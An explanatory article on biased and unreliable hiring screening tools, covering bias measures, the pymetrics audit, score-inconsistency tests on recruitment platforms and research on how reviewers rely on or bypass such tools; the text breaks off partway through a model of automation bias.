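# Biased algorithmic decision support in hiring: how users learn when to rely on it and when to bypass it

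## What a biased screening tool is and what it means to rely on it

A screening tool is software that scores, ranks or recommends applicants before a person decides whom to advance. Employers use these tools to handle large numbers of applications, and some admissions offices use them too. A tool counts as *decision support* when the final decision stays with a person, the *reviewer*, who may be a recruiter, hiring manager or admissions officer. Some tools are biased, meaning that they treat groups of applicants differently, for instance by recommending White applicants more often than Black applicants for the same job. The reviewer can follow a biased tool, overrule it or decide without it. How the bias affects applicants depends on which of these the reviewer does, and for which applicants.

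### Between application and offer

*Recruitment rewired*, a report by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), draws on conversations with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 about how they automate recruitment. The employers mostly used these tools early, before any direct human contact. According to the ICO's *Key findings*, they did so for vacancies that attract many applicants and for graduate or early-career jobs, where a CV may reveal little. In one example, a company receives around 10,000 applications for 100 places and asks everyone who meets the basic requirements to complete a personality assessment. Other tools score CVs, performance in computer games, or interview transcripts. Some employers begin with yes-or-no "kill questions", such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK.

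A reviewer may think of several connected tools as one. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) describes chains in which a parser extracts the text of a CV, a ranking algorithm orders the candidates and a threshold cuts the list. Different companies supply the parts. A parser that shows no bias on its own may contribute to discrimination once an employer combines it with a particular ranker and cut-off. Employers often receive only a high-level summary of how the product works.

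The reviewer sees the output as a score, a rank, a recommendation or a short written summary, often several at once. *Humanless Resources*, published by the British campaign group Privacy International in July 2026, gives examples from two recruitment platforms. Manatal gave one test candidate a 23% match, with a sentence crediting a graduate degree and noting a lack of project management. Talenteria gave another 7 out of 10, with a comment on the candidate's short legal experience. Different employers can also see the same score in different forms. The vendor pymetrics, which assesses applicants through online games, computes a score between 0 and 1 and divides it at 0.5 into "recommend" and "do not recommend". Some of its clients see red, yellow and green instead, and others see five tiers, according to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026).

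Applicants with high scores get more human attention than those with low scores. A high scorer may go on to an interview with the hiring manager, while software may reject an application below a set threshold before a recruiter can review it, as the ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) tells applicants. Even when a manager clicks "reject", they may be relying on the low score alone. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* contrasts this with how a manager considers a successful candidate's score, profile and responses together. The regulator concluded that many employers probably rely on solely automated decisions at some point in the process, including some who believe they are using decision support. It based this on voluntary conversations, not an audit, so it does not estimate how common the practice is across the economy.

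### Relying, overriding and bypassing

A recruiter *relies* on a screening tool when its recommendation determines her decision, for example when she rejects an applicant because the tool marked him "do not recommend". She *overrides* the tool if she sees the mark, reads his CV and invites him anyway. She *bypasses* it if she invites him on a colleague's word without consulting the tool. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers who studied pymetrics, told Smith that a referral can let a candidate skip algorithmic screening altogether (*Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, 2026).

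An override and a bypass can look the same in an employer's records, as a low score next to an invitation. But a recruiter who overrides the tool has seen its recommendation, which may have influenced how she read the CV even though she decided against it. A recruiter who bypasses the tool avoids that influence, but she has no second opinion to check her own prejudices.

Most reviewers presumably mix these behaviours. *Selective reliance* means relying on the tool for some candidates and not for others, for whatever reason. *Appropriate reliance* means following the tool's advice when it is better than the reviewer's own judgement and rejecting it when it is worse. A recruiter may be relying appropriately if she follows the tool on engineers, whose work she does not understand, and ignores it on salespeople, whom she judges well. *Selective adherence* means following the advice more readily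 when it matches the reviewer's stereotypes about the candidate.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept automated advice without adequate checking, while *algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject algorithmic advice even when it is better than the alternative. Both terms can apply whether or not the tool treats groups unequally.

### Two measures of bias

Bias in a tool means a measurable difference between groups, either in how often the tool recommends them or in how often it gets them wrong. For the first measure one needs only the tool's output and the applicants' group. The recommendation rate of group $g$ is

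$$s_g=\frac{\text{applicants in group } g \text{ whom the tool recommends}}{\text{all applicants in group } g}$$

and the *impact ratio* compares it with the rate of the most-recommended group:

$$r_g=\frac{s_g}{s_{\text{highest}}}$$

Under the US *four-fifths rule*, an impact ratio below 0.8 is a sign of *adverse impact*, a disparity large enough to prompt scrutiny under employment discrimination law. Suppose a vacancy has 200 White and 100 Black applicants, and the tool recommends 120 of the White applicants (60%) and 45 of the Black applicants (45%). The impact ratio is 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75, which is below the 0.8 threshold.

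A small pool can produce such a gap by luck. Bommasani and colleagues therefore also require statistical significance, using the test

$$z=\frac{s_{\text{highest}}-s_g}{\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{n_{\text{highest}}}+\frac{1}{n_g}\right)}}$$

where $n$ is the number of applicants in each group and $\hat p$ is the recommendation rate of the two groups together. A value of at least 1.96 counts as significant. The vacancy above gives about 2.46. With the same percentages but only 40 White and 20 Black applicants, the value falls to about 1.10, and the gap could easily be chance.

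The rule comes from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, now plans to rescind the interpretive parts of those guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC projects final action in November 2026 in its agenda. The ratio remains a usable measure of disparity whatever happens to the rule's legal standing.

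The second measure asks about mistakes. A *false rejection* turns down a suitable candidate and a *false acceptance* advances an unsuitable one. For each group,

$$\text{false rejection rate}_g=\frac{\text{suitable applicants in group } g \text{ whom the tool turns down}}{\text{all suitable applicants in group } g}$$

$$\text{false acceptance rate}_g=\frac{\text{unsuitable applicants in group } g \text{ whom the tool recommends}}{\text{all unsuitable applicants in group } g}$$

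Suppose half of each group in the first example could do the job well. If the tool rejects 10 of the 100 suitable White applicants and 15 of the 50 suitable Black applicants, the false rejection rates are 10% for White applicants and 30% for Black applicants.

The two measures can give conflicting results. If a tool recommends the suitable half of one group and a random half of the other, its impact ratio is 1, yet it rejects none of the suitable people in the first group and about half of those in the second. Conversely, a tool that makes no mistakes will fail the four-fifths rule if 60% of one group's applicants are suitable and only 45% of the other's.

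Error rates are more useful to a reviewer because they indicate for whom the tool's advice is likely to be wrong. But they are much harder to obtain, since an employer rarely learns how the people it turned away would have performed. Bana advises employers to let a random subset of applicants through the first stage, whatever the tool recommends, and see how they fare.

### One vendor and 156 employers

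Bommasani and colleagues carried out the largest independent study so far of a deployed screening tool. They obtained pymetrics' records of 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 games that measure traits such as risk-taking, planning and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random profiles in its database, then scored applicants by how they had played. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. The researchers count these as rejections, because a typical position drew about 2,400 applications, too many for anyone to read them all.

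Pooled across every position, the recommendation rates look acceptable. They were 58.3% for White applicants, 56.8% for Hispanic, 53.3% for Asian and 52.5% for Black applicants, which puts the ratio of the Black to the White rate at about 0.90. An earlier analysis by researchers from pymetrics had likewise found no difference that would prompt scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, as US guidelines do when they assess an employer, and found adverse impact against Black applicants at 10.62% of positions and against Asian applicants at 5.32%. These positions drew a disproportionate share of the applications:

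| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of their applications that went to positions with adverse impact against them | 25.87% | 14.74% |
| Number of those applications | 39,986 | 115,317 |
| Extra recommendations if the tool had matched the most-recommended group's rate there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Pooling hides this because disparities in opposite directions cancel out. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' plain-language account, describes a hypothetical tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse work and rarely for finance. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 100 Black and 100 White applicants apply for each job. The tool recommends 70 Black and 50 White applicants for the warehouse, and 30 Black and 50 White applicants for finance. Across both jobs, it recommends half of each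 group, so the impact ratio is 1. In finance alone, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.6.

A recruiter who fills finance jobs may therefore face a bias that the vendor's overall audit does not show, even if the audit is accurate. Bana thinks this partly explains what the team found, since buyers tend to take an audit at face value. Grouping positions by occupation is also too coarse, because it masked the disparities except in architecture and engineering.

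The cause of the disparities is less clear. The scores did not use applicants' names or CVs, and pymetrics aimed to remove bias from each model it built. Bana guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race, and adds that the current employees a firm's model is trained on may not be diverse. She says the study contains no causal evidence.

The researchers expect their figures to understate the total because about 60% of applicants did not state their race, and the tests covered only positions where at least 30 applicants had. They had no measure of how good the applicants were, so they could show bias in recommendation rates but could not measure error rates. They also could not observe what hiring managers did with the recommendations. The data come from one vendor's games and end in 2022, so the percentages should not be applied to the language-model CV scorers that employers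 can buy today.

"Monoculture" in the paper's title means that many employers depend on the same or similar algorithms. Of the people who applied to four pymetrics-screened positions, 10% were recommended for none of them, as were 4% of those who applied to ten. Both figures are higher than they would be if the outcomes were independent. In an earlier experiment, economists sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, and applicants were rejected everywhere they applied about as often as they would be if the outcomes were independent. The comparison is imperfect, because the experiment counted callbacks for entry-level jobs, while pymetrics screened for jobs up to director level. Still, it suggests that an applicant wrongly rejected by one employer's tool is less likely to pass the next employer's screening if both use the same vendor, which makes it more valuable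 for a reviewer to catch the mistake.

### When the same CV gets two scores

An *unreliable* tool gives different scores to the same application, which is a separate fault from bias. The pymetrics models were reliable, since a given model always gave the same gameplay the same score, but many of them still recommended groups at unequal rates. A tool with erratic scores may not disadvantage any group.

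Privacy International tested Manatal and Talenteria for unreliability in January and February 2026, using the method described in its *Technical Annex* (2026). Staff opened free trial accounts as an employer on both platforms and posted ten identical vacancies for a legal officer and ten for a technologist. Two staff members each applied to all the vacancies for one role, using the same CV every time. They also sent each CV ten times to a single vacancy, and repeated the first round with CVs that ChatGPT had written from the job advertisement.

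On Talenteria, identical CVs received scores from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10. In a later round, the testers set the platform to reject anyone below 6, so a difference that large could determine whether a candidate was interviewed or rejected. On Manatal, one ChatGPT-written CV for the technologist job scored 55% on one submission and 78% on another. Talenteria's automated video interviewer scored the same scripted answers between 4.9 and 6.0. Threshold sorting was also inconsistent. It put two technologist applications with a score of 2.83 in the reject folder, but not others with the same score.

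Both platforms also scored the ChatGPT-written CVs above the candidates' own, although one ChatGPT-written CV still had a blank template line in place of the degree. Talenteria (2026) replied that it does not deliberately favour such CVs, but that a CV tailored closely to the job description contains more matching terms. These higher scores would create a bias between groups only if some groups used ChatGPT more than others, which nobody tested here.

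Talenteria acknowledged that its scores may vary and said that qualified human reviewers may also weigh the same CV differently. It said it has since moved from OpenAI's GPT-4 generation of models, which it used at the time, to GPT-5 models. Manatal did not respond. The tests covered two candidates and two trial accounts, which is enough to show that the fault occurs in software on sale but far too little to estimate how often. The tests did not compare demographic groups.

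The testers also found that a recruiter on Talenteria could override a rejection by moving the candidate into the accept folder, but could not change the candidate's match score. A colleague who took over the file would see a low score beside an acceptance and might think the acceptance was a mistake. The company says that recruiters can now replace the match score with their own.

A recruiter who suspects that a tool is unreliable can submit one CV twice and compare the scores. But detecting bias requires comparing scores across many applicants whose group is known, and a reviewer with sixty applications for one vacancy may have too few to distinguish bias from chance.

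## When following a biased tool pays the person who uses it

A reviewer who follows a screening tool saves time on each candidate but accepts its mistakes. If she reviews applications by hand, she spends that time and makes her own mistakes. With a biased tool, the better choice can differ between groups of candidates, even for a reviewer who has no prejudice and only wants to do her job efficiently.

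### The comparison in minutes

Suppose the tool is wrong about a share $e_g$ of the candidates in group $g$, counting false rejections and false acceptances together, and the reviewer working by hand is wrong about a share $h$. Each error costs her the equivalent of $c$ minutes, perhaps in wasted interviews or a vacancy that stays open. Following the tool takes $t_f$ minutes per candidate and reviewing by hand takes $t_r$. The price of time, $p$, is 1 on an ordinary day and rises when work piles up. Her expected costs per candidate are

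$$\text{following}=e_g\,c+p\,t_f\qquad\qquad\text{reviewing}=h\,c+p\,t_r$$

In an invented example, the tool is wrong about 10% of applicants in group A and 35% in group B, and following it takes half a minute per applicant. Hand review is wrong about 20% of applicants in either group and takes 6 minutes per applicant. Each error counts as a loss of 40 minutes.

| | Cost of errors | Time | Total |
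|---|---|---|---|
| Following the tool, group A | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Following the tool, group B | 14 | 0.5 | 14.5 |
| Reviewing by hand, either group | 8 | 6 | 14 |

The reviewer does best to follow the tool for group A and bypass it for group B. For group B the margin is only half a minute, and rearranging the two formulas shows how little it takes to tip it. Following pays whenever

$$e_g-h<\frac{p\,(t_r-t_f)}{c}$$

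On an ordinary day the right-hand side is 5.5 ÷ 40, or about 0.14. The reviewer therefore gains by following any tool that is wrong about fewer than about 34% of candidates, even though she would be wrong about only 20% herself. If the price of time rises by a tenth, this limit passes 35%, and she should follow the tool for group B as well. If the price of time doubles, the cost for group B is 15 when she follows the tool and 20 when she reviews candidates herself.

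At that point the reviewer benefits from following the tool, but doing so is not appropriate reliance, because the tool's advice on group B is still worse than the reviewer's own judgement.

The calculation also assumes that she knows the tool's error rate for each group. If she knows only the average, which is 22.5% when the groups are the same size, she will estimate the cost of following the tool at 9.5 for both groups and never review anyone in group B.

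### Errors that cost the reviewer nothing

So far, every error has cost the reviewer the same. In practice, an unsuitable candidate who reaches the interview wastes an hour that people remember, while a suitable candidate who never gets one leaves no trace. To see what this changes, split the errors in the example as follows:

| Errors per 100 candidates | False rejections | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|
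| Tool, group A | 5 | 5 |
| Tool, group B | 30 | 5 |
| Hand review, either group | 10 | 10 |

Now suppose the reviewer loses nothing from false rejections, though she still has to fill the vacancy and so cannot reject everyone. Her loss is 2.5 for either group if she follows the tool, and 10 if she reviews by hand. She therefore follows the tool for both groups, even on a quiet day, because its far worse performance for group B no longer affects her loss.

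For every 100 candidates in group B, she saves 550 minutes and advances 5 fewer unsuitable people, but she also rejects 20 more suitable ones. If 50 of the 100 are suitable, the false rejection rate rises from 20% to 60%.

If the two kinds of error were swapped, so that the tool wrongly advanced 30 members of group B and wrongly rejected 5, she would lose 12.5 by following it and would go back to reviewing by hand. A reviewer with these incentives checks the tool's decisions when it wrongly advances many members of a group but follows them when it wrongly rejects many.

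### How a sensible choice harms the group served worst

The reviewer keeps the time she saves, while candidates bear most of the cost of the extra errors. The 40 minutes in the example measure only her own trouble. They leave out what losing a job means to the applicant. In the first version of the example, where all errors count, her choices lead to these error rates:

| Errors per 100 candidates | Group A | Group B | Everyone, if 80% are in group A |
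|---|---|---|---|
| Hand review only, no tool | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Follows the tool for A, reviews B by hand | 10 | 20 | 12 |
| Follows the tool for both | 10 | 35 | 15 |

When the reviewer follows the tool only for group A, a gap opens between the groups, but no one in group B is worse off than before. When the reviewer is short of time and follows the tool for both groups, group B does much worse than it did under hand review. The average for all candidates is still better than it was without the tool, 15 errors instead of 20, because group A is much larger. An employer that tracks only the average would conclude that the tool had improved its hiring.

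This example generously assumes that hand review is equally accurate for both groups. If the reviewer's prejudice made her wrong about 40% of group B, following the tool would be better for that group too.

### What deadlines and queues do to reliance

The example assumes that people weigh errors against time. Experiments give some support for this, though the tasks were very different from hiring. In *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System*, Solans, Beretta and colleagues (2022) had more than 400 online participants play an oil-drilling game in which a tool of high, medium or low accuracy suggested where to drill next. How closely participants followed the suggestions roughly matched the tool's accuracy. But the game showed them the yield after every click, and a recruiter gets no such feedback on the people she rejects. Some versions of the tool were also "biased", but this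 meant that they ignored a site's environmental impact, not that they treated people unequally.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct evidence on time pressure. Participants chose medicines for imaginary aliens by working through a set of logical rules. An AI adviser recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw the advice together with the puzzle, others gave their own answer first and could then revise it, and a smaller group had no advice. The researchers created time pressure with two clocks. One timed the whole session, and the other counted down a recommended 60 seconds per puzzle and turned red at zero, though participants could keep working after that.

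In the second experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with or without the clocks. *Overreliance* is the share of wrong or inferior recommendations that participants adopted. *Accuracy* is the average score, with half a point for an inferior medicine.

| | Accuracy: no clock → clock | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | – |
| Advice shown with the puzzle | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
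| Own answer first, then advice | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

When people under time pressure saw the advice from the start, they nearly halved their time and lost only 3 points of accuracy, compared with 15 points without advice. Relying on the adviser was reasonable under time pressure because it was usually right. However, the share of bad recommendations that people accepted rose from 41% to 59%.

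If a screening tool is biased, that jump would affect some groups of candidates more than others. Suppose, for illustration, that recruiters accept wrong advice at these same two rates for everyone, and that the tool errs on 10% of group A and 35% of group B, as before. Of every 100 candidates in each group, the errors that get through would rise from about 4 to 6 in group A and from about 14 to 21 in group B. The deadline would hurt group B more even if recruiters treated both groups the same.

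The first experiment, with 159 people, gave a weaker result. Each participant alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the clocks, and overreliance on advice shown with the puzzle rose only from 51% to 56%, which could be due to chance. Swaroop and colleagues noticed that people who had worked against the clock kept working fast after it disappeared, which made the two conditions harder to compare. If recruiters do the same, they could keep rushing after a busy season ends. People who overrelied in the first half of a session also tended to do so in the second, so whether a wrong recommendation gets corrected may depend on which recruiter reviews the application.

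Time pressure can make people rely less on the tool. In an experiment by Cao and co-authors, which Swaroop and colleagues summarise, participants first made their own decision and then saw the advice. Giving them less time for the second step usually reduced their reliance on the advice. This fits the idea that people weigh how much time each option takes, since someone who has already decided saves time by ignoring the advice.

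Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026), in *Algorithm Reliance*, studied a queue instead of a clock. Participants played customer-service workers who recommended one of eight jokes to each customer, judging by the customer's ratings of four others. They worked five rounds of five minutes and earned more for recommendations that customers liked and for short waits. Under high load, a new customer arrived every eight seconds on average. The instructions that Snyder and colleagues gave participants show that the algorithm's suggestion appeared only when a worker clicked a button for it, so workers could bypass the algorithm altogether. About 400 people took part, according to the University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*

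Workers were more willing to use the algorithm's advice when the queue was longer or the algorithm was better. They served customers faster than workers without an algorithm only when both were true, and in that condition they increasingly defaulted to the algorithm in later rounds. In the other conditions, workers used up the time they might have saved by deliberating about the advice, although they would have earned more by working faster. Workers with the worse algorithm made slightly worse recommendations than workers with none.

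Deliberation also changes the numbers in the hiring example, which allowed half a minute for following the tool, too little to think about whether the recommendation makes sense. If the reviewer spends three minutes thinking about it and then accepts it, following the tool for group B costs 20 when her time is valued at double the rate. Reviewing by hand costs the same, so the tool saves her the most when she accepts its recommendations without questioning them.

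People can also misjudge the error rates. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) report an online fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when the AI gave a confident prediction, an effect Dell'Acqua has likened to falling asleep at the wheel. Yet they still followed confident predictions too little, and would have been right more often if they had just accepted them. The main reason was overconfidence in their own information rather than distrust of the AI.

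Overconfidence could protect group B. If a reviewer errs on 20% of candidates but believes she errs on only 5%, then at the doubled price of time she estimates the cost of hand review at 14, compared with 15 for following the tool. She therefore keeps reviewing group B by hand and makes fewer mistakes about it than the tool would. The same belief would be harmful if the tool were better than she is for everyone.

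Agarwal and colleagues use their results to derive an efficient division of labour, in which software decides the cases where the AI is confident and people decide the rest after seeing the AI's estimate. They assume that the AI's probabilities are accurate, and they give all correct decisions equal weight. But a biased screening tool's probabilities may be inaccurate for one group. If the tool is confident but wrong about many candidates in group B, the software will decide their cases without human review, even though they need it most.

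### Measuring appropriate reliance

How often a reviewer agrees with a tool reveals little about whether she relies on it appropriately, since she might have reached the same decision alone. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore have people decide first, then show them the advice and let them revise. They set aside every case in which the first decision and the advice agree, and calculate two ratios from the rest. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) spells out the terms. *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) measures how often people accept a correction:

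$$\text{RAIR}=\frac{\text{cases where the person switches to the correct advice}}{\text{cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was correct}}$$

*Relative self-reliance* (RSR) measures how often they withstand bad advice:

$$\text{RSR}=\frac{\text{cases where the person keeps the correct first decision}}{\text{cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong}}$$

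A perfect reviewer scores 1 on both ratios, while someone who always follows the tool scores 1 on RAIR and 0 on RSR. Separate ratios help because a change can improve one and worsen the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations using examples raised RAIR compared with explanations listing the important features, but RSR was lower with examples than with no explanation.

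Neither ratio reveals who bears the errors. Return to the hiring example and suppose that the tool's mistakes and the recruiter's are independent of each other. The two will then disagree as follows:

| Per 100 candidates | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter wrong at first, tool right | 18 | 13 |
| Recruiter right at first, tool wrong | 8 | 28 |

A recruiter who always follows the tool abandons 8 correct judgements in group A and 28 in group B, yet her RSR is 0 in both groups, as if she treated them equally. If she follows the tool only for group A, she is applying one blanket rule to each group, but her pooled scores of 0.58 for RAIR and 0.78 for RSR make her look somewhat able to tell good advice from bad.

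The blanket rule may still be the best she can do. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which a person can learn to recognise, from random ones, which have no pattern. If a tool's errors are purely random, the person should always follow either the tool or their own judgement, whichever is better on average. Bias makes the errors partly systematic, because a candidate's group helps predict whether the advice is wrong, but within a group the errors may still look random.

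Another difficulty is that recruiters usually see the score along with the CV, so there is no first decision to record. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work with this more common arrangement, and add that a person who has already committed to an answer may cling to it. They write the accuracy of the final decisions as

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{final}}=A_{\text{correct}}+O_{\text{correct}}$$

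where $A_{\text{correct}}$ is the share of all recommendations that are right and that the person accepts, and $O_{\text{correct}}$ the share that are wrong and that she overrides. Take ten recommendations, seven of them right. A reviewer who overrides the three wrong ones reaches 100%, and one who overrides three right ones reaches 40%. Both accepted 70% of the advice.

Accuracy alone can also mislead, since it may rise only because people accept more advice, right or wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar pattern. Adding written explanations to AI advice raised average appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations did not lead people to override wrong advice more often, which is what matters for candidates whom a tool misjudges. People overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without.

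Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to judging reliance case by case after the fact. A person who follows advice that is 90% likely to be right has decided well, even if it turns out to be wrong. They define the reliance level as the probability of following the tool when it and the person disagree:

$$\gamma=\Pr\left[\,a=y^{AI}\mid y^{AI}\neq y^{H}\,\right]$$

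Here $a$ is the final decision, $y^{AI}$ the tool's recommendation and $y^{H}$ what the person would have decided alone. They then compare the person's actual performance $B$ with three others. The baseline $R_\varnothing$ is the better of always following and never following. The benchmark $R$ is the best that an ideal decision-maker could do with the same information, and $R^m$ is the best she could do if she had to follow the tool as often as the person did. The shortfall then divides into two parts:

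$$\text{reliance loss}=\frac{R-R^m}{R-R_\varnothing}\qquad\qquad\text{discrimination loss}=\frac{R^m-B}{R-R_\varnothing}$$

Reliance loss comes from following the tool too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases (the word has nothing to do with discrimination against groups). In the hiring example, with 100 candidates in each group and the group as the only clue to who is right, the baseline is 80% correct and the benchmark 85%. Three recruiters would score as follows:

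| Recruiter | Reliance level | Correct decisions | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the tool for group A only | 39% | 85% | 0 | 0 |
| Follows it in 39% of disagreements in each group | 39% | 79% | 0 | 1.2 |
| Always follows it | 100% | 77.5% | 1.5 | 0 |

The second recruiter relies on the tool exactly as often as the first, but does slightly worse than she would without it. An audit of how often recruiters override the tool would show no difference between the two.

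This pattern also appears in real data. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers had suspected overreliance, and participants did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this barely lowered their performance. Most of the loss came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions, so telling people to trust the AI less would have helped very little. The size of that loss depends on how much an ideal decision-maker could have known about each question. That is hard to estimate when no two questions are alike, but the finding held under both a generous and a cautious estimate.

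Because the framework uses payoffs, it can weight false rejections and false acceptances differently. Whoever sets those weights also decides what counts as appropriate reliance on the tool. If false rejections carry no weight, the ideal decision-maker has no reason to override the tool's rejections. A recruiter could then leave every false rejection in group B uncorrected without any measured loss.

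## Why reviewers stop checking recommendations

The reviewer in the worked examples follows the tool when she gains by it. Automation bias can also lead reviewers to stop checking without considering whether they gain by it. Most of the evidence for this comes from fields other than hiring. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 experimental studies, of which 11 concern healthcare and only two concern human resources.

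### From recommendation to decision

Suppose a recruiter opens an application and sees "42% match" above the CV. She forms an opinion of the candidate before reading anything he wrote. She then skims the CV for the reason behind the score, finds a year without a job and stops before reaching the second page, which describes the project that qualifies him. She rejects him, sincerely believing that she has read his CV.

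In an experiment by Agudo and colleagues, summarised by Romeo and Conti, people who saw an AI's suggestion before forming their own judgement were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. A separate experiment suggests that attention then follows the advice. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues gave radiologists heatmaps that marked suspicious areas of a mammogram. When the AI was wrong, the radiologists tended to diagnose too much, probably because they concentrated on the marked areas and neglected the others.

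People also search for less evidence. In one of the two human resources studies, which covered personnel selection, Kupfer and colleagues found that people checked recommendations less when a dashboard heavily condensed the candidates' data. Their decisions were no worse, although people who checked more thoroughly decided more accurately. An earlier review by Lyell and Coiera concluded that people are more likely to trust a system too much when its output is hard to verify. A match score is hard to verify because the recruiter would have to read the whole CV and compare it with the others.

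Even a recruiter who reads everything may give the score too much weight. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka distinguishes people who never look for contrary evidence from people who notice it but discount it in favour of the automated advice. Recruiters cannot rely on memory to tell which of these happened. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested airline pilots in simulated flights where the automation sometimes failed, and some pilots later "remembered" confirming signals that had never appeared.

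Researchers disagree about whether the lapse in attention and the biased decision are one phenomenon. Some distinguish *automation complacency*, which means monitoring a system too little, from automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) argued that the two overlap and share the same mechanisms of attention and decision-making, and Romeo and Conti use the terms interchangeably. Anyone who wants to prevent the mistake needs to know its cause, because a recruiter who never opened the CV has a different problem from one who read it and deferred to the score.

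### Following wrong advice and missing what the tool leaves out

An *error of commission* means following wrong advice without verifying it, or despite evidence against it. An *error of omission* means missing something because the system did not point it out. In the classic experiment on both, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people's errors in a simulated flight with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the participants were 80 student volunteers, half of whom had the aid. Skitka's NASA report details what appears to be the same experiment.

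The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. During the session, they had to respond to 100 events by pressing a button. Half the students had an aid that announced the events and gave instructions. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for another six. Skitka told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always correct.

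| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 on which the aid was silent | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Only one student with the aid followed none of the wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six. Yet the group with the aid did better overall, because it gained about 11 correct responses where the aid was right and lost about 6 where it was silent or wrong. These students estimated that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so overestimating the aid cannot explain why they followed it.

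In hiring, errors of commission and errors of omission can both lead to a false rejection. A recruiter makes an error of commission when she turns down a suitable applicant because the tool marked him "do not recommend". She makes an error of omission when the tool displays the top 20 of 300 applicants and she never looks for the suitable one in 140th place. She can question the first rejection because the applicant's name and recommendation are in front of her, but nothing on the screen prompts her to look for the second applicant.

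Some evidence suggests that errors of omission are harder to prevent than errors of commission. In another experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick trained people to recognise automation bias, which reduced errors of commission but not of omission. Working in pairs reduced neither. Matzen and colleagues, also in Romeo and Conti's review, found that people had more trouble noticing a target that an AI had missed than a false alarm it had raised. If recruiters are similar, a tool that leaves suitable members of one group off the shortlist makes the kind of error they are least likely to catch. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn against attributing all such omissions to "over-reliance", because they can have several causes and training does not address every one.

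The effects in medicine can be very large. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. More experienced radiologists were less likely to wrongly assign a higher-risk category, but errors of omission were about equally common in every group.

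These results cannot show how common automation bias is, because Romeo and Conti searched specifically for studies of automation bias or over-reliance. Three of the studies they included found no such bias. In those studies, people followed advice more readily when it agreed with what they already believed.

### Why a better tool can get less scrutiny

If people checked less only when a tool deserved it, automation bias would do little damage. Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, uses a simple model to show how an improvement in the tool can nevertheless make the final decisions worse. A candidate is either suitable ($q=1$) or not ($q=0$), and a share $p$ of candidates are suitable. The tool produces a score $s$ between 0 and 1, with the densities

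$$f(s\mid q=1)=a\,s^{a-1}\qquad\qquad f(s\mid q=0)=a\,(1-s)^{a-1}$$

The number $a$ measures the tool's precision. At $a=1$ the score is pure noise, and as $a$ grows it comes ever closer to the truth. A recruiter who sees the score can work out how likely the candidate is to be suitable:

$$P(q=1\mid s)=\frac{p\,s^{a-1}}{p\,s^{a-1}+(1-p)(1-s)^{a-1}}$$

A correct decision is worth 1 to her. She can also examine the candidate herself at a cost $C$ between 0 and ½, which in the model always reveals the truth. If she relies on the score, her chance of error is whichever is smaller, the probability that the candidate is suitable or the probability that he is not. She therefore examines the candidate only when that chance is at least as large as the cost, which means when

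$$C\le P(q=1\mid s)\le 1-C$$

A more precise tool gives more scores near 0 or 1, so fewer candidates fall in this range. To see the effect, suppose that half the candidates are suitable and that $C$ is 0.2:

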